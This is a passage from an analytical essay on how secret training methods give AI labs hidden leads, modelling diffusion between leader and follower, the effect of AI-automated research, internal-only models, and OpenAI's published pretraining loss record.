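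A half-life of six months fits much better. It implies advantages of 2.2-fold and 3.6-fold, which require distillation to be worth 4.5-fold and 5-fold. The inputs are too rough to confirm the half-life, but they make an exclusive advantage of a few times more believable than one of a hundred times. This argument concerns the American lead over China and doesn't limit the secrets that OpenAI and Anthropic keep from each other, because the advantages from those secrets could cancel out.

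The size of the gap also doesn't show which way methods are moving. Epoch AI points out that American labs can copy Chinese methods too, especially when Chinese developers publish them. If both sides learn from each other equally, the lab with ten times the compute keeps its advantage.

### Do labs have much secret technique at all?

*How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, by Buck and Anders at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, makes the clearest argument that undisclosed methods don't hide a large lead. It compares a job at a frontier lab with a crystal ball that shows what outsiders will know later. Buck's median guess is that the job is as useful as seeing 2.5 months ahead, and the median answer among the lab employees he asked was similar.

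He thinks architecture and algorithms have been the least important part of what insiders know. An employee mostly learns one company's secrets and still has to wait for news of the others. He himself hears a good deal of gossip as an outsider. He also points to how closely open-weight models follow closed ones.

If the 2.5 months applied to methods, it would be worth a factor of about 1.3 with threefold progress a year and 1.5 with sixfold, less than the formula gives for a six-month half-life. But Buck is asking which information would help make AI go well. A recipe that halves training costs could be extremely valuable to a competitor without affecting Buck's view of the risks. He says that none of the known changes to model architecture since GPT-1 matters for understanding alignment, yet some of those changes saved a great deal of compute.

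Buck and Anders also acknowledge that distillation weakens the comparison with open models. In the calculation above, the leader's methods look half as good as those behind the open model, but they look nearly twice as good after adjusting for a fourfold gain from distillation.

Data may be a bigger problem for the argument. Buck notes that even open-weight developers keep their mixtures of training data secret, but doesn't consider this very important. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's view that most efficiency gains come from data. Downloading a model's weights doesn't reveal how its developer chose and wrote its training text.

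The past examples in the post support this. Buck says that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla result before DeepMind published it, and that OpenAI learned well before others that more reinforcement learning on long tasks would not be enough for enormous gains. He has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about training models to reason at length. If that is true, OpenAI misjudged how exclusive the field's most famous secret was, which is a reason to be cautious about an outsider's impression that labs have few secrets.

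## How hidden leads change when AI does the research

A secret's half-life gives a lab a steady lead only if research keeps a steady pace. With threefold progress a year and a half-life of six months, undisclosed methods make a lab about 2.2 times as efficient as it would otherwise be. If AI agents took over much of the research and raised progress to thirtyfold a year, the same half-life would give a nearly twelvefold advantage. Secrets would have to reach a rival in about a third of the time to bring the advantage back to 2.2.

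### A leader, a follower and the gap between them

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this situation for two countries, one of which is ahead. Capability runs from 0, a model that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, a model that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's progress each month is

own research + 0.106 × gap to the leader

The last term is diffusion, which is knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader by any route. If diffusion were the follower's only source of progress and the leader stood still, the gap would halve every 6.5 months (0.693 ÷ 0.106).

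In the model, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that halts. Catching up takes longer than the original lag because diffusion slows as the gap closes. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start, but the follower covers the last stretch mostly through its own research.

Gan solved for the values of diffusion and the follower's own research that reproduce the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time. Those two figures are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not measurements. The result is sensitive to these judgements. In a simplified version of the model with the same catch-up time, diffusion accounts for 94% of the follower's progress if the lag is four months and 58% if it is eight.

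The fitted follower also seems too weak to represent China. At equal capability, its own research moves at 13% of the leader's speed. Speed in the model rises with the square root of compute, so the leader would move that slowly if it had only 1.7% of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that many Chinese labs have a tenth of the leader's compute, which would give a follower 32% of the leader's speed. Gan also tried followers at 27% and 42%, with the same six-month lag, and they caught a halted leader in 9.1 and 7.6 months, respectively.

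The table shows the gap as a multiple of its starting size, calculated from Gan's equations and original values. The steady leader keeps its starting speed. The accelerating leader's research capacity doubles every year, and its improving models also make each unit of capacity more productive.

| Month | Leader halts | Steady leader | Accelerating leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
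| 6 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 18 | Follower ahead | 1.3 | 11 |

The gap to the steady leader grows at first because the follower starts slower, then shrinks as the follower's own research speeds up. The gap to the accelerating leader grows elevenfold in 18 months, although diffusion closes the same share of it every month. By then the follower's rate of improvement has risen about tenfold, but the leader's has risen 28-fold.

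A simpler case shows why. If both sides have constant speeds, the gap settles where the follower's total progress equals the leader's:

gap = (leader's speed − follower's own research) ÷ share closed each month

If the leader gains 10 points a month, the follower's own research adds 2, and diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month, the gap settles at 8 ÷ 0.106, or about 75 points. If AI doubles the speed of both sides' research, the gap doubles to about 151 points. It stays at 75 only if diffusion also becomes twice as fast.

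When the leader is accelerating, a shorter lag in months can still mean a large gap in capability. The follower's lag falls from 6 months to 4.9, but in those last 4.9 months the leader covers nearly two-thirds of the distance from automated engineering to superhuman science.

### Whether rivals' AI can keep up

The follower also has AI agents, which could speed up diffusion. If agents can turn a rumour into working code in days, a method may not stay secret for months. Labs using similar agents might also discover the same training methods independently, just as people using similar models to search for software already find the same bugs.

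The follower's agents would be worse, though. In Gan's model, the same compute produces ten times as much research progress at the top of the capability scale as at the bottom. After 18 months of acceleration, the leader's better model makes its research 4.4 times as productive as the follower's for the same compute. If the leader sells access to that model, the follower can use it too, but AI Frontiers points out that a lab has little reason to give competitors a tool that speeds up their research.

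Agents also can't remove the wait for a new training run. If the leader's efficiency grew thirtyfold a year, it would grow 2.3-fold during a three-month run, compared with 1.3-fold if it grew threefold a year. But the leader has to train its models too, and long runs might keep it from reaching the thirtyfold rate.

Tests of agents that reproduce published research don't show whether AI speeds up a leading lab's research more than it speeds up rediscovery by followers. The agents had a paper to follow, and the tests didn't compare a leading lab's agents with a follower's. Faster rediscovery could cancel the leader's gain, but only if rediscovery sped up about as much as the leader's own research.

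### Fewer people who know

Automation could also reduce leakage. If agents find a method, write the code and run the experiments, fewer employees need to understand it, and fewer can take it to another lab.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI largely automates AI research during 2027. Dean treats a lab's secrets as secure against an attacker if the attacker can't get more than 1 kilobyte (less than a page of text) of the lab's most useful 10 kilobytes of information from the past month. Stealing the weights would mean moving about 2 terabytes. Dean says this is about a million times as much data, but by these figures it is about two billion times as much.

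Dean expected about 2,000 people at the leading American company to have broad access to recent secrets through 2026. That number would fall to 200 and then to about 100 in 2027, because agents would do more of the research and the company would restrict what each employee knows. Dean assumed that 0.5% of these people would leak to China at first, roughly the rate of spies among the Manhattan Project's most important staff, and that the share would peak at 1% in 2026.

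If each person has a 1% chance of being a leaker, a group of 2,000 would include about 20 leakers. Cutting the group to 200 leaves about two, and if each person's risk is independent, the chance that at least one remains is still 87%. With 100 people it is 63%. A tenfold cut in staff therefore does much more to reduce gossip and job moves than to keep out a determined intelligence service, which may need only one source. Dean similarly expected one spy to keep access until August 2027 and secrets to be fully protected only in 2028.

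In the scenario, China trails by about six months until it steals the leading company's weights in early 2027. China has sources inside the company well before then, so Dean must be assuming that stolen methods alone don't close the gap, which fits American labs' advantage in compute. The forecast date for the theft of the weights hasn't arrived, and the assumed number of spies is based on a wartime comparison and polls at security workshops.

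Agents also create new risks because they keep written instructions, code and results, including details that a human team would have kept in their heads. A thief who copied those records might need much less help than the laboratories that struggled to build the TEA laser. Whoever stole the weights of an agent capable of research could also use it to find new methods.

### Silent leads

A lab could use a new method only in models it never releases. Rivals would then have no product to examine and no announcement to prove that the method works. The resulting advantage is a silent lead, the most extreme kind of hidden lead.

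The estimated four-month half-life after an announcement can't apply to such a method. The months before an announcement are a better guide, but the six dated cases are too few to show whether secrets at that stage have a half-life of seven months or many years.

Gan's model doesn't distinguish between visible and hidden leads. The follower learns from the leader's true frontier, even if it consists of models nobody outside has used. If rivals learn less from unreleased models, the diffusion rate should be lower than 0.106. Gan finds that halving the rate lengthens the time needed to catch a halted leader from 12 months to only 14.9, because the follower relies more on its own research near the end. The effect is larger if the leader keeps moving. In the constant-speed formula, halving the rate doubles the gap at which the two sides settle.

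For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether labs would choose secrecy, among other topics. They report in their summary that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. In their more detailed count, only half of those who answered clearly expected this.

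| Reason to keep the model internal | Interviews | Reason to release it | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing it would help competitors | 12 | The company needs revenue and investors | 10 |
| Compute is scarce and worth more in research | 10 | Governments may intervene | 7 |
| Others could copy or misuse the model | 6 | The company's business or culture favours openness | 6 |
| | | Customers in other fields can create more value with it | 4 |
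| | | Secrets won't hold anyway | 3 |

The counts show how many people raised each argument, not how strong it is. One researcher guessed that $100,000 of compute might replace $1,000,000 of researchers' pay, in which case selling that compute to customers would be a waste. A startup founder replied, in effect, that labs have to raise another $20 billion every year and can't do that if they hide their best work.

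Another participant suggested that a lab could do both by training a large model, keeping it private, and selling smaller models distilled from it. Customers would pay and investors would see progress, while rivals could copy only the weaker models. This seems more likely than complete secrecy, but it would partly expose the lead, because rivals could infer from the smaller models that a better one exists.

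Labs also like to publicize their achievements. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had achieved a gold-level Olympiad score, so its lead was public.

Outsiders may also gain access to models that a company keeps internal. AI Frontiers notes that in the same month, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

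The best recent test of what outsiders can see began on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The record leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. Pachocki acknowledged that it showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

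The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased model that OpenAI had also plotted. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

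Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and the unreleased model is further ahead. The post also reports the researcher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small, and it changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the older comparisons.

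If the acceleration is real, OpenAI made its biggest pretraining gains in years and outsiders had no measurement of them for about nine months. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own shows a matching break in trend. Researchers at METR suggest that test scores depend on both a model's loss and how well it uses a long answer, and that the balance between the two has shifted over time, so scores can rise without much change in loss.

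The loss figures show how well OpenAI's methods worked, but a rival can't reconstruct the methods from them. Outsiders do have a plausible explanation for the jump. A commenter on the forum LessWrong argues in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that most of it follows from widely known facts. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then have used spare computing power for a few larger runs, each taking three or four months.

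On this account, ordinary human research and a delayed increase in scale explain the jump, and AI agents need not have contributed much. The commenter calls it the hypothesis to beat rather than an established fact. Pachocki's own forecast points to a later date for AI's contribution. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks AI could help bring about a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027.

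Pretraining can also improve without a secret algorithm. Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, and reported the results in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, a post on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast site. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and settings made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, so the ratio may differ at the frontier. If it holds, a rival trying to copy OpenAI would need its data or its know-how for producing data, and an outline of the model's design would help much less.

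Rivals' results don't show OpenAI getting ahead of them. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, and METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. Before 2026, Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's stayed fairly flat, so part of OpenAI's acceleration may be catching up. The two companies measured loss on different text, so nobody can tell from the curves which has the better base model. On the overall capability index, their best released models were about level in November.

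The cause of Anthropic's own acceleration can be disputed in a similar way. A late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a long-running forum thread, pointed out that OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index started rising about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's change to AI agents helping with research. The commenter asks whether it simply came from large-scale reasoning training, a year after OpenAI saw the same gain. If so, Anthropic may have understood o1's method within weeks, as rumoured, and still needed a year to get the full benefit. A follower's slow progress would then be weak evidence of when it learned the secret.

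### What an outside observer could watch

Observers worried that one company could gain too much power need signs of an advantage that the company has reasons to hide, and no single sign is conclusive.

| Possible sign | Why it could matter | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A lab reports results from unreleased models, and the wait for their release gets longer | Its internal models are moving away from public ones | Safety tests, or models too expensive to sell |
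| A lab turns away paying customers while its supply of chips grows | It values its own AI research more than revenue | It is training one unusually large model |
| Research staff shrink but progress speeds up | Agents do more of the work and fewer people know the methods | Earlier investments are paying off |
| Strong rivals can't match a known result for many months | The method is hard to find without better AI | Rivals lack compute or have other priorities |
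| A lab stops publishing a measurement it used to share | The next figure would reveal a lead | Legal advice, or a measurement that no longer works |

Public rankings alone are a weak guide to hidden leads. Epoch AI lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the record holder in November 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro 23 days later. Such changes show that the models companies sell are closely matched, but either company could have had a much better one in reserve. METR's tests have the same limitation. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' research abilities were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure.

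Loss and capability scores are more informative together. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had similar pretraining loss, so an observer following only loss would have missed the 22-point rise in capability score between them. Capability scores alone would not have revealed OpenAI's pretraining jump in 2026.

It would also help to measure what the leader can do that followers can't, because a lag in months can shrink while the gap in capability grows. One sign of an accelerating lead could be that a lab solves research problems that competitors' agents can't solve with the same time and compute. If several labs reach that point together, research may still accelerate out of public view, but no single company would have the advantage.

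Governments could require companies to provide information they now share only voluntarily. AI Frontiers proposes that American companies disclose their most capable internal systems, how they use them and how they protect them, and that the government's AI testing centre evaluate models earlier in development. Several researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed preferred reporting on the automation of AI research to fixed limits on it. Companies could report to a regulator in confidence, so that competitors don't learn which methods are worth looking for.

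Partial disclosure leaves a lot to interpretation. METR's chart of Anthropic's models included unreleased ones but little of the underlying data. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew the chart with several trend lines. The points fitted a one-time jump with Claude Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. How far ahead such a lab will be in a year depends heavily on whether it made one jump or is still accelerating, and outsiders can't tell which from a handful of points with most of the evidence withheld.
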